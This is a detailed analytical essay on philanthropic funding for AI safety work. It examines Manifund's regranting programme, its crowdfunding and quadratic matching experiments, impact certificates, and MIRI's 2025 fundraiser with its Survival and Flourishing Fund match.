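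Some of the money reached recipients that the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), avoids. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000, and two of them mentioned its difficulty in raising money from the usual sources. In February 2025 Adam Gleave, the 2018 donor lottery winner, gave $100,000 from his regranting budget to SaferAI, a French organisation that rates how well AI companies manage risk. He noted that SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

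Advocacy has received far less. The 2025 cycle includes $10,000 for a campaign to build support for an AI treaty between the United States and China, and $5,000 for Evitable, a new nonprofit that addresses the public about AI risk. Regrantors gave more to culture and journalism, including $100,000 for a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to machines. Manifund generally does not permit grants for lobbying or election campaigns, but the regrantors' own interests probably affect advocacy funding as much as this rule does. Most of them are technical researchers or work closely with such researchers. In 2023, when regrants made up nearly all of Manifund's grants, technical AI safety projects received $1.57 million and AI governance projects $112,000.

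### Who filled the pots

In 2023 the five large budgets came from an anonymous donor, D. Eleven smaller ones, about $400,000 in all, came from Manifund's own funds. Most of that was a general-support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from Jaan Tallinn. D and Tallinn therefore paid for nearly everything.

Manifund hoped that good grants would encourage other people to add to the regrantors' budgets. Anyone could do so through the site, but very few did. Individual donors preferred to pick projects themselves. Manifund also sought a larger funder. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application* proposed recruiting more regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and increasing the budgets of those who had done well. Open Philanthropy turned the application down.

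It is unclear who funded the next round. Regrantors gave about $1.9 million in 2023 and $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, which leaves roughly $1.2 million of the dashboard's total for the period in between. Manifund announced that it had raised $2.25 million for 2025 but did not name the donors.

Manifund's 2025 and 2026 appeals describe regranting as a good fit for people who give at least $50,000 a year, care about AI safety and don't have time to learn the field. Donors at that level can also nominate regrantors who share their priorities. Someone giving $500 can add to a regrantor's budget but has no say in who becomes a regrantor.

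In regranting so far, experts have given out large donors' money in small amounts. This has spread decisions among 22 people, when one or two donors might otherwise have made them. But the programme is as dependent on a few large donors as the organisations it supports. The small gifts to regrantors' budgets could not have kept it going if D and the other large donors had stopped giving.

### The Timaeus calculation

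Manifund's main evidence that the programme works is the later success of Timaeus. The group received a further $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023, and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2025. In June 2026 it announced a merger into a new organisation, Resolution. Manifund says Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date.

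Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup and its donors had been investors. The calculation has three steps:

- Timaeus gets credit for 20 percent of Resolution's grant, which is $32 million.
- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and $32 million is about 53 times as much.
- The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund puts at its whole regranting budget to date.

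This assumes that all gifts in a year count as one funding round and that Timaeus sells the same fraction of itself in every round. If Timaeus sells 20 percent each time, for example, raising $599,700 implies a value of about $3 million and raising $32 million implies a value of $160 million. The second value is 53 times the first whatever the fraction is, because the fraction cancels out.

But this is the growth in the organisation's value, not in an early investor's stake. If Timaeus sold new shares worth 20 percent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first investors would keep only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of the fraction they had bought. Their gain would then be about 27-fold and their stake worth $3.9 million, which is less than Manifund's total regranting budget. So on Manifund's own startup comparison, this one grant paid for the whole programme only if Timaeus sold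 quite small fractions of itself.

The 20 percent credit is also a guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Manifund chose 20 percent to be conservative, partly because Geoffrey Irving might deserve much of the credit for the grant. Before dilution, the stake would be worth $19 million at 50 percent credit and $1.9 million at 5 percent.

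More importantly, the size of a grant doesn't show how much good it will do. Nobody yet knows how useful the research funded by the $160 million will be, and even if it proved useless, Manifund's calculation would still show a 53-fold gain. A startup's share price can be wrong too, but an investor can at least sell the shares, whereas nobody has offered $7.6 million for the regrantors' part in Timaeus.

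A large later grant shows that professional grantmakers thought highly of the organisation, which is reasonable evidence that Hubinger judged the team well. It is less clear what his judgement changed, because other funders liked the team too. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have received its later money without the regrant. By the same startup arithmetic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 would have grown to $24 million. The best thing about the regrantors' grant is that it came first, but the method does not count this because it treats 2023 as a single round.

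Hoogland says the early money let the group start months sooner, and he is fairly sure the regrantors' public endorsements helped it win later grants. His account is plausible, though gratitude may bias it. The regrant probably gave a small team a few extra months of work and somewhat improved its chances with other funders.

Manifund thinks a few months are worth a great deal. It cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its own research. The comparison is loose because a group that starts three months sooner in 2023 will not necessarily be three months further along when AI research is automated. It may later have to wait for staff, computing power or a new idea.

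Manifund also picked Timaeus as its example after seeing how it turned out. This is less of a problem than it seems, because Manifund compared Timaeus's value with the programme's whole budget, which includes the money spent on failures. Venture investors judge their funds in the same way. But Manifund both picked the example and estimated its value while asking for money. Donors would learn more if an outside evaluator examined a random sample of the 201 projects and asked what each would have done without its regrant.

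### Other early grants

Manifund's money could have made much more difference to some of the other successes it lists than to others. In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness. Long had a plan for experiments and contacts at the main AI companies, but was unsure whether to ask anyone for support. The grant let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems. Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview, and evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release. Long might have founded Eleos anyway, but no large funder had supported him before Becker did.

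Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, through Manifund in July 2023, when it was a game about the inner workings of language models. Its creator later turned it into tools that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use, and four other funders supported it. Manifund deserves credit for backing the right person, though it did not foresee the product. Also in July 2023, Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who later worked with Neuronpedia, received $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch's budget for six months of work. He now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute.

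ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and politics, ran part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker and Hubinger gave it about $37,000 in 2023 and 2024, its first outside funding. Becker argued that philanthropists avoided China for political reasons and because they lacked expertise. ChinaTalk has since hired full-time staff and won support from several larger funders, including Coefficient.

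Manifund concedes that Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users, is a less exciting example than the others. Three regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023, but only after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided $2 million. Manifund estimates that Apollo later raised about $20 million from investors and puts the gain on its regrant at roughly tenfold.

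The regrants that came first were often small. Many small donors could afford to give $2,500, and some could afford $7,200, but they didn't know, as Becker did, that Long was worth supporting and had not asked anyone for funding. Regranting is therefore valuable partly because of what the expert knows, and Manifund publishes some of that for free. A small donor who reads a regrantor's reasons can give to the same project directly, although the regrantor may have already filled the funding gap.

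### Part-time and professional grantmakers

Manifund relies on people who make grants in their spare time. It argues that an outsider's first $100,000 will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Suppose a large funder ranks its applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. The last project it funds is only slightly better than the ones it rejects. To do more good with $100,000, an expert needs to know of just a few projects better than that one.

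This argument works only if the professionals would not have funded the expert's projects anyway. If they would have, the regrant frees their money for the next project on their list, which they would otherwise have rejected. The regrant then achieves no more than slightly increasing the professionals' budget would. Economists call this displacement. To limit it, Manifund tells regrantors to look for grants that are "local, small & fast", and it considers organisations that have raised over $1 million less suitable recipients.

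Regrantors have not always followed this advice. In March 2026 four of them each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which develops tools for public oversight of AI. They may have independently judged it a good use of money, but they can't all have discovered it through a private network. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a well-funded research organisation, for a confidential test of AI models. Richardson objected that outsiders could learn little from a secret project and that better tests might help companies train more capable systems. Chen noticed that the less suitable grants tended to be large ones from a single, very busy regrantor to an established organisation.

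Busy regrantors are also slow to make grants. In 2023 most of those with $400,000 budgets made few grants, and much of their money was still unspent a few weeks before the end of the year. They then recommended so many grants that Manifund ran out of money and had to refuse two it would otherwise have approved. It is unlikely that so many good projects first appeared in December. Hubinger was an exception. He made nine grants, and Manifund increased his budget. For 2025 Manifund asked regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work, but three of the first ten it announced made no grants that cycle.

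One of the three was Aidan O'Gara, a professional grantmaker at Longview. Manifund had invited him because Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000 and may not want to endorse risky ones publicly. A personal budget removes both obstacles, but a grantmaker still has to find time to use it.

Manifund also argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation. A foundation has to recruit, train and manage staff, and good candidates often prefer to do research themselves. A regrantor can keep their job and look for opportunities while doing it. If their grants turn out well, Manifund can increase their budget. However, it may take years to learn how the grants turned out, and the argument about the first $100,000 gets weaker as the budget grows. An expert who knows of three excellent projects may have to settle for ordinary ones once the excellent ones have enough money.

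Regrantors work alone, so they don't have to persuade anyone, but nobody else is responsible for catching their mistakes. A commenter on the 2023 launch who had worked for the Long-Term Future Fund said that he made better decisions in a team and liked the fund's practice of averaging its members' scores. Regrantors can discuss grants with one another, but this sometimes leads each to hold back in the hope that another will pay. Chen saw this happen with Timaeus and Apollo.

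A public grant can also bring in other money. In 2024 Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 towards an annual survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech and his colleagues. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) saw the project in a forum post and offered more. Open Philanthropy planned to add $5,000 after the survey had raised about $10,000, as one of its employees wrote in reply to a post by Austin Chen. Other donors on Manifund gave $12,000. Manifund has since said that the publicity led Coefficient to "fund the rest". That overstates Coefficient's share, but the example still supports Manifund's point about publicity.

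The network of regrantors is quite closed. At least three of the ten announced for 2025 had worked at organisations that Manifund's regrantors had funded. Manifund presents this as a way to reward good work with influence, and admitted in 2023 that its first group was heavily concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several regrantors work for AI companies, where they learn things that outsiders don't, but they may hesitate to fund campaigns against their employers, especially since the site publishes their names beside the grants.

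### The 2026 programme

For 2026, Manifund set a minimum of $2 million and a target of $5 million. With $2 million, it would give ten to fifteen regrantors $100,000 each to start with, and more to those who made promising grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to fifteen proven regrantors and $50,000 each to twenty others, leaving $1 million to distribute later.

In September Manifund published a list of 34 people it would like to recruit, and proposed giving each a $50,000 budget if it raised $2 million. Many had agreed, but Manifund did not yet know whether others were interested. It said it wanted to do more for policy and advocacy. Its candidates included Nathan Calvin, who has worked on state AI safety laws at the advocacy group Encode, and Michael Trazzi, who organises protests against the race to build advanced AI. If they received budgets, they could find campaigners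 the way Hubinger found Hoogland, although Manifund's limits on lobbying would still apply.

Manifund also wanted some regrantors to contribute their own money. Staff at AI companies had often been good regrantors, and many could now afford to fund part of their regranting budgets. A separate offer was open to anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026. These self-funded regrantors would choose the grants, and Manifund would do the paperwork. This is closer to ordinary giving than to regranting, since no donor delegates the decision to someone else. Its main attraction is that donors can support individual researchers from a donor-advised fund without asking each researcher to find a fiscal sponsor.

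Self-funded regrantors can also lend or invest money through Manifund. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has arranged investments of $400,000 in the company Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. Repayments and profits normally return to the regrantor's account and can fund further grants. A donor can also promise to buy a particular piece of work, and one promised $10,000 for three long essays. However, the $50,000 minimum excludes nearly all small donors.

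In September, Manifund was still raising money for the 2026 budgets. It has published no total since, so it is unclear whether it reached even the lower target.

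## Crowdfunding single projects on Manifund

Someone with $50 can give directly to a project on Manifund, though they can't become a regrantor. Anyone may post a proposal on the site, and anyone else may fund it. Manifund opened the site to proposals in 2023, mainly to give its regrantors more to choose from, and received 150 that year. Manifund reported that, to its staff's surprise, about forty people with no earlier connection to the organization also gave a total of $95,000.

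The forty donors gave an average of nearly $2,400 each. One of them, Dylan Mavrides, gave $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom, as much as Bloom received from a regrantor's budget. Even so, these donors chose the projects themselves rather than leaving the choice to an expert or a lottery winner.

### How a project page works

An applicant describes the project, signs a grant agreement, and sets a minimum amount, a funding goal and a deadline. Under Manifund's current rule, the applicant receives money only if donors pledge at least the minimum before the deadline. Otherwise the pledges go back to the donors. Manifund must also approve the project, under the same legal limits as a regrant.

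Applicants answer a standard set of questions about their budget, team, other income and how the project might fail. Readers can question applicants in public comments. The page also lists donors by name, with the amount each has offered.

A visible donor list helps later donors see whether anyone they trust has already given. It may also deter people who want to support a campaign their employer would dislike. One possible remedy is Spartacus, a platform for joint commitments whose founders wanted to let people pledge anonymously and reveal their names only once enough others had joined. The blogger Scott Alexander announced a grant for it in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024).

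### Why a minimum helps

Suppose a project needs $10,000 and would achieve nothing with less. A donor considering a $100 gift thinks one percent of the finished project would be worth $300 to them, but sees only a one in four chance that others will give enough. Without a minimum, they would pay $100 for an expected value of $75. With a minimum of $10,000, they pay only if the project goes ahead, so the expected cost falls to $25 and the gift becomes worth making. If many people were holding back for the same reason, they can now all pledge, which makes the project much more likely to go ahead.

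Even with the minimum, a donor who expects the project to reach $10,000 without their $100 may keep the money and let others pay.

To protect donors, the minimum must also be close to the amount the project needs. Applicants have a reason to set it lower, because a high minimum may leave them with nothing.

A large donor can attach a similar condition to a matching pledge. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco used by AI safety groups, appealed for $450,000 in March 2026. According to Manifund's *The Fox Says* (2026), an anonymous donor offered to match gifts dollar for dollar up to $100,000, but only if Mox raised at least $50,000. If Mox had raised $49,000, the next $1,000 would bring in $50,000 from the matching donor. Earlier donors could not be sure their gifts would be matched, since Mox might not have reached the threshold.

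### Apart Research's emergency appeal

In June 2025 Apart Research (2025) asked for $954,800 to get through the next twelve months. Apart runs weekend hackathons on AI safety and helps the best participants turn their ideas into published research. It had held 42 hackathons with more than 3,500 participants, and its researchers had published 22 peer-reviewed papers. Its existing funding was about to run out. It set out what smaller sums would buy:

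- $120,000 would keep the organisation in existence, but with fewer staff and cuts to all its programmes.
- $238,700 would pay for three months of research and events.
- $477,400 would last until the end of the year.

The minimum on the page was $10,000. This was less than a tenth of what Apart needed to survive in reduced form, so donors had almost no protection against paying for an organisation that then closed.

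With about three weeks left, ten people had offered a total of $346, in sums from $10 to $60. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, a donor who had given Apart about $300 the previous December asked why it had no reserves and why it needed $10,000 before it could collect anything. Apart replied that it had confidently expected a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned out to be short of money itself. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart had hoped. Apart admitted that it had planned its growth assuming its grants would keep rising as they had since 2022.

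Four regrantors then gave most of the roughly $135,000 that Manifund records for the project: $100,000 from Richard Ngo, $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, $5,000 from Gavin Leech and $50 from Nuño Sempere. Other donors gave roughly $20,000. Most of that probably came from a few larger donors, because it would have taken nearly 600 people giving the average of the first ten gifts to raise it.

According to Apart's own budget, $20,000 pays for about a week. That is also twice the minimum, so if those donors had given the same amount without the regrantors, Apart would have collected their money and still been unable to continue its work.

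The appeal as a whole raised much more than the Manifund page. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* puts the total in July 2025 at $619,921, about 65 percent of the goal. It attributes this to the Manifund campaign, but the Manifund page accounts for only $135,000, so about $485,000 must have come from elsewhere. That money could include large grants, so it isn't evidence of small-donor giving.

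Apart Research survived, and its co-founder Esben Kran became chairman and interim chief executive. His main task was to find a successor while he built up Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. Apart told its donors that it was reorganising its staff and planning more frequent hackathons. By late 2025 it was running at full capacity and asking for gifts of $1,000 to $12,500 to accept more qualified applicants.

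AI Safety Camp also raised money on the site. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, which requested $500,000 for Manifund's own staff and experiments, named the camp and MATS as examples of projects that people could crowdfund there. But crowdfunding on this scale is a poor substitute for one institutional grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp in 2025, more than twice what the forty individual donors gave to all of Manifund's projects in 2023.

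### Quadratic matching

An ordinary matching pledge gives a person with $1,000 ten times the influence of a person with $100. Quadratic matching favours projects with many donors, because it adds up the square roots of a project's gifts and squares the sum. A hundred gifts of $10 then count as $100,000, while one gift of $1,000 counts as $1,000. If only these two projects shared a $100,000 matching pot, the first would get about $99,000 and the second about $1,000.

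The formula comes from the economics of public goods, things such as clean air that benefit everyone whether or not they pay. People contribute too little to public goods because each considers only their own benefit. If the project receives the full quadratic total, one more dollar from a donor who has given *g* raises that total by *S*/√*g*, where *S* is the sum of the square roots of all the donations. In the example, each of the hundred donors has given $10 and *S* is about 316, so another dollar from any of them brings the project $100. A self-interested donor keeps giving until their own benefit from the project's last dollar falls to √*g*/*S* dollars. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the project's last dollar is worth one dollar to the donors as a group, and spending on the project ought to stop there.

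Manifund tried the method in August 2024 with $200,000 from a single anonymous donor. Half went to members of the effective altruism community as allowances that they had to give to projects. Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024) offered everyone $100, plus $100 for each of seven qualifications, such as pledging ten percent of one's income or organising a local group. The other $100,000 was for matching their donations. People could add their own money, which Manifund matched on the same terms.

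The theory does not fit this arrangement well. The pot was fixed, so a larger match for one project meant smaller matches for the rest. Participants couldn't keep their allowances, and most charitable donors are trying to benefit someone else. A reader of Manifund's announcement suspected that the last two differences undermined the claim that the method was optimal.

Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants. The payments recorded on Manifund's matching account, also called *EA Community Choice*, come to $99,230 across 54 projects:

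| Recipient | Match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 | 25% |
| Act I (research on how AI systems and people behave in groups) | $14,830 | 15% |
| Connect For Animals | $14,216 | 14% |
| New Roots Institute (animal welfare) | $10,071 | 10% |
| The other 50 projects | $35,485 | 36% |

Half the projects received less than $500. Ten smaller AI safety projects received $4,110 in total, including $1,501 for MATS. The match could provide most of a popular project's funding. It supplied about two thirds of the $21,100 that Manifund's *Animal welfare* records for Connect For Animals.

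The formula makes such concentration likely. Doubling the number of equal gifts quadruples a project's count, so Lightcone could have received fifty times as much as the typical project with only about seven times as many donors. Manifund also suggested that people rewarded projects they had already benefited from, which favoured organisations like Lightcone, whose website many participants used, over new projects.

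Quadratic matching is also open to collusion. If two project leaders each give $400 to their own project, each project counts as $400. If they instead split their money equally between the two projects, each counts as $800, even though the total donated is the same. One person with several accounts could do the same. Manifund watched for duplicate accounts but otherwise mostly trusted people, reasoning that the sums were small and nobody could withdraw the money for personal use.

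*Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, by a forum member called Arepo and his partner, reports that most participants who had their own projects gave them nothing, though a handful gave them their whole allowance. The rules allowed this, but Arepo thought it lost the information that made the exercise valuable. The allowances ran out before his partner could claim one, so the couple spent three evenings dividing his $600.

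The couple spread the money widely, partly because of the match. Giving $600 to one project adds about 24 to its sum of square roots, while giving $25 to each of 24 projects adds 5 to each project's sum. Token gifts therefore attract matching money efficiently, but other people can learn little from them about which project the donor thinks is best. The couple did read the proposals carefully. Arepo found the AI projects less convincing than the animal welfare ones, possibly because the better AI projects already had funding.

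Quadratic matching lets small donors direct a large donor's money, but only while the large donor agrees. One community organiser was uneasy about accepting money from an unnamed donor so soon after FTX. Manifund replied that the donor was a committed effective altruist whom its staff knew and respected.

### Impact certificates

Manifund's other mechanism, impact certificates, would give more influence to donors who choose well. A project sells shares to early supporters. If it succeeds, a later funder buys the shares at a price that reflects the good it did. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives the example of a team that needs $5,000 to build a model for forecasting pandemics. An investor called Ivan pays $3,000 for half the shares. The model works, a foundation values the result at $18,000, and Ivan sells his half for $9,000. He can use the $6,000 profit only for charity, but he now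 has three times as much to give.

An auction sets the opening price. Each investor offers a sum and states the highest project valuation at which they would buy. Manifund accepts offers from the highest valuation downwards until all the shares are sold, and everyone pays at the lowest valuation accepted. For example, offers of $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000 and $2,000 at $6,000 would buy the whole project at a valuation of $6,000.

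The later funder has an easier job than an ordinary grantmaker, who has to predict which projects will work. Investors take the risk that a project fails. A small donor with good judgement could in principle build up a large charitable budget over several rounds.

Manifund ran five rounds between 2023 and 2024:

| Round | Money | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants | $30,000 paid to 20 projects | projects seemed weaker than those in Alexander's earlier grant round |
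| Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest | nothing for certificate holders | only five essays had certificates, and none won |
| ChinaTalk essay contest | $6,000 prize pool | no investors took an interest |
| Manifold Community Fund | $16,000 paid to 12 projects | the best projects had raised nothing in advance |
| Astral Codex Ten grants market | about $50,000 invested in 12 projects | too few investors |

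Alexander judged the forecasting round. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update* gave the total funding for successful projects as $20,000 to $40,000, depending on how many deserved the money. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later estimated that, excluding shares a founder had probably kept, investors had paid $26,000 for work worth $21,000 to $31,000. By that estimate, investors roughly broke even, which is respectable for a first attempt but gives them little reason to spend time searching for neglected projects.

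The Manifold Community Fund paid for improvements to Manifold, the prediction market that Manifund grew out of. The best projects succeeded without early investors, so Manifold concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. Its staff also found judging slow and tedious, and finished the last evaluations a month late.

In the last round, five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying successful projects in 2025. But every project on sale had first failed to win a direct grant from Alexander, who had already funded most of the obviously good ones. When investors stayed away, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, plus an extra $5,000 to one who had written especially thoughtful comments. The total of about $17,000 came from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. The volunteers mostly enjoyed the work, but many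 found the auction confusing, and most projects needed far more than $500.

By spring 2024 Manifund had not found a use for certificates that led to better funding decisions. A comment on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that selling shares means giving up part of a future prize, so founders had little reason to prefer certificates where ordinary donors were available.

Even with more investors, certificates would do little for work that large funders avoid, because investors make money by predicting what a later funder will want to buy. If no large funder will pay for a protest campaign before it happens, few are likely to pay for it afterwards, and the shares will be worthless even if the campaign succeeds.

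### Does the crowd find projects or follow experts?

In the 2025 cycle, the eight projects that regrantors backed most heavily raised $1.24 million on Manifund, about $1.11 million of it from regrantors. That share overstates regrantors' importance on the site as a whole, because these projects were selected by how much regrantors gave them. Lightcone received $103,000 of the remaining $124,000, and Apart received $20,000. Five of the other six projects received almost nothing from anyone but regrantors, even though well-known experts had publicly endorsed them.

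Lightcone and Apart may have received more gifts because they brought their own supporters, people who had used LessWrong or taken part in a hackathon, while the other projects had no such following. This is likelier than small donors simply following experts, because the other projects should then have attracted more gifts. The regrantors may also have filled the smaller projects' budgets before anyone else needed to give.

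An unfamiliar project can attract many small donors. In 2024 a plan to build drones that kill mosquitoes spread on Twitter and drew many small donations, but it was easy to understand and had already won one of Alexander's grants. Manifund's staff also counted the planned feature film about humanity losing control to machines among their most popular projects, although two regrantors supplied nearly all of its $100,000.

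Public pages help experts find projects. In 2023, Austin Chen spent half of his regranting budget on proposals that strangers had posted, including Neuronpedia, a game that later became a widely used research tool. A small donor could have found Neuronpedia on the same page and paid the whole $2,500.

Small donors also know things that grantmakers don't. Michal Bravansky, who gave Apart $100, said he valued its individual fellowships in a field full of standardised programmes. Apart said that such personal stories had mattered more to its appeal than it expected, and that it had given them too little space in its grant applications. These comments take little effort to write, and grantmakers deciding on much larger sums can read them.

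## MIRI's 2025 fundraiser

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns the public and policymakers about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. It previously spent two decades mainly on technical research into making such AI safe. In 2025, it launched its first fundraiser since 2019. MIRI (2025) explained that generous gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary.

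MIRI's current work is a kind of advocacy that governments don't fund. In 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI's staff also drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The fundraiser was partly meant to find out how many of the people who had funded MIRI's research would pay for this work.

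### The target and the response

MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it wanted $16 million, and it was on course to end 2025 with $10 million. It therefore set a target of $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which had promised to match the first $1.6 million of donations dollar for dollar.

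Unlike Apart Research, MIRI was in no danger of closing. It could have kept going for about fifteen months without new donations. It wanted the money to plan further ahead and add to its communications team of about seven people. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1,802,437. The match brought the total to $3,409,437, or 57 percent of the target. Even so, this was the most that any MIRI fundraiser had ever raised. An earlier record-holder was the summer drive of 2015, for which Soares (2015) reported the results:

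| | Summer 2015 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gifts | $631,957 | $1,802,437 |
| Donors | 263 | about 350 |
| Mean gift | about $2,400 | about $5,150 |
| Matching money | none | $1,607,000 |

US consumer prices rose by more than a third between the two drives, so the mean gift grew by somewhat more than half in real terms. The 2015 mean also includes gifts from some large donors who would normally have offered a match but gave directly that year. Counting SFF's money as one more gift raises the 2025 mean to about $9,700.

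The number of donors grew much less, by about a third in ten years. MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one, so the true number was somewhat higher. Only 195 of the donors were new, although millions of people had watched interviews with the book's authors. New donors gave 38 percent of the money, an average of about $3,500 each, and the 155 returning donors gave 62 percent, an average of about $7,200 each. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices had fallen in late 2025, which may have kept away some donors who had supported it in better years.

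Most people gave far less than the mean. Only about 50 gave roughly $5,000 or more. If the other 300 gave an average of $1,000, for example, then those 50 gave about $1.5 million, an average of $30,000 each. MIRI calls all its individual donors "small donors", but a few of them may have given quite large amounts.

### A slow December

About three quarters of the way through the campaign, MIRI had raised $547,024, half of it matching money. In *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* on LessWrong, Mueller (2025) asked why MIRI was struggling. One commenter projected that direct gifts would reach only about $368,000 by the deadline. Another feared that MIRI would lose at least $1.2 million of the match, gave about $1,000 and publicised the appeal on Twitter. A third guessed that MIRI was promoting the fundraiser so little because other funders were ready to step in, but said this was pure speculation.

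Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more evidence before they gave. One commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and argued that secrecy might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was really appealing only to donors who will pay for a range of unusual experiments without a detailed justification of each, and that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

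The employee considered the book and MIRI's early theoretical research clear successes. A large research project in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though the employee still thought it had been the right bet. The critic asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, and why a donor should choose it over other groups that also take risks but answer such questions. Another commenter pointed out that the $6 million might otherwise go to the world's poorest people or to other AI safety organisations.

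A large donor can settle such doubts by talking to MIRI's leaders, but someone giving $500 has to rely on what MIRI publishes. MIRI's approach therefore works best with people who already trust it, which is consistent with returning donors giving a large share of the money.

MIRI received $514,853 before December 25 and $1,287,584 in the last seven days of the year, including $582,427 on December 31. Fear of losing the match probably helped, since some donors said they were trying to secure it. But MIRI had set the match deadline for December 31, which is also the last day Americans can make a gift that reduces that year's taxes. Many charities see a rush then, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the match.

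### How the match worked

Jaan Tallinn made the pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI. The three evaluators on its Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of that, and the Main Track's evaluators, who included Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, accounted for only $46,000. The match that hundreds of donors were trying to secure therefore existed mainly because at most three evaluators recommended the money and Tallinn was willing to follow their advice.

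SFF listed $1,392,000 of this as a matching pledge and $215,000 as an earlier fast grant. Some of SFF's fast grants also depended on matching gifts, and MIRI told donors that it would receive the whole sum only if they matched it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the general rules. An applicant chooses how much it would like as an ordinary grant before any matching begins, how much it hopes to raise from others, the deadline, and a matching rate between 25 cents and $4 per outside dollar. An applicant that asks for a $35,000 ordinary grant and hopes to raise $50,000 at a rate of $2 can receive a match of at most $100,000. If SFF recommends $100,000 in total, the first $35,000 is an ordinary grant and the other $65,000 depends on outside gifts. If SFF recommends $250,000, the match reaches its $100,000 maximum and the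 remaining $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

Applicants accept these conditions because a match boosts their ranking at SFF. To set the boost, the software first divides the budget as if there were no matches. It then estimates how much more good each applicant's funding would do with the outside gifts, allowing for the chance that they won't come in. If the estimate is 30 percent more, the software multiplies the evaluators' valuation of every dollar to that applicant by 1.3 and divides the budget again. A lower rate brings a bigger boost, because each of Tallinn's dollars must bring in more from other people, but it also makes the full match harder to claim. MIRI chose a rate of one to one. Lightcone Infrastructure had a much smaller match at a lower rate.

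SFF matches whatever an applicant raises, as long as at least $10,000 of matching money is due for the quarter. MIRI's match therefore had no large threshold like the one in the Mox appeal. Gifts from foundations and wealthy individuals count as well as those from small donors, and so do gifts that donors promised before the pledge or made without knowing about it. An applicant can exclude particular donors if it wants the match to bring in new ones. The pledge isn't legally binding, but SFF says it reflects a strong intention to pay.

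### When a match changes the total

In the LessWrong discussion, a part-time SFF worker said that the match was real because the unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn if MIRI raised too little. People often suspect that a matching donor would have paid anyway. SFF's budget is flexible, so Tallinn would not necessarily have given that money to other applicants.

Whether a particular gift brings in matching money depends on how much other people give. Let *r* be the matching rate and *p* the probability that the other gifts will fall short of the amount needed to claim the full match. If a gift is too small to close the gap by itself, each dollar brings the recipient an expected 1 + *rp* dollars. MIRI's rate was 1, so a donor who saw the low total in December and thought there was a 75 percent chance of a shortfall could expect a $1,000 gift to bring MIRI $1,750. A donor who was certain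 that MIRI would raise $1.6 million anyway could expect the same gift to bring only $1,000.

On MIRI's final count, direct gifts exceeded the amount needed for the full match by $195,437, so losing any one donor who gave less than that would not have reduced the match. But in January MIRI had counted only just over $1.6 million. It added the rest as cheques posted in December, employers' contributions and grants from donor-advised funds arrived. Under SFF's written rules, only money received by its deadline counts. If SFF applied them strictly, MIRI may have barely qualified, and even modest gifts may have brought in matching money.

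Donors can also make a difference as a group even when no single donor does. Without the $582,427 given on December 31, direct gifts would have totalled $1,220,010 and MIRI would have lost $386,990 of Tallinn's match, or 66 cents for each dollar given that day.

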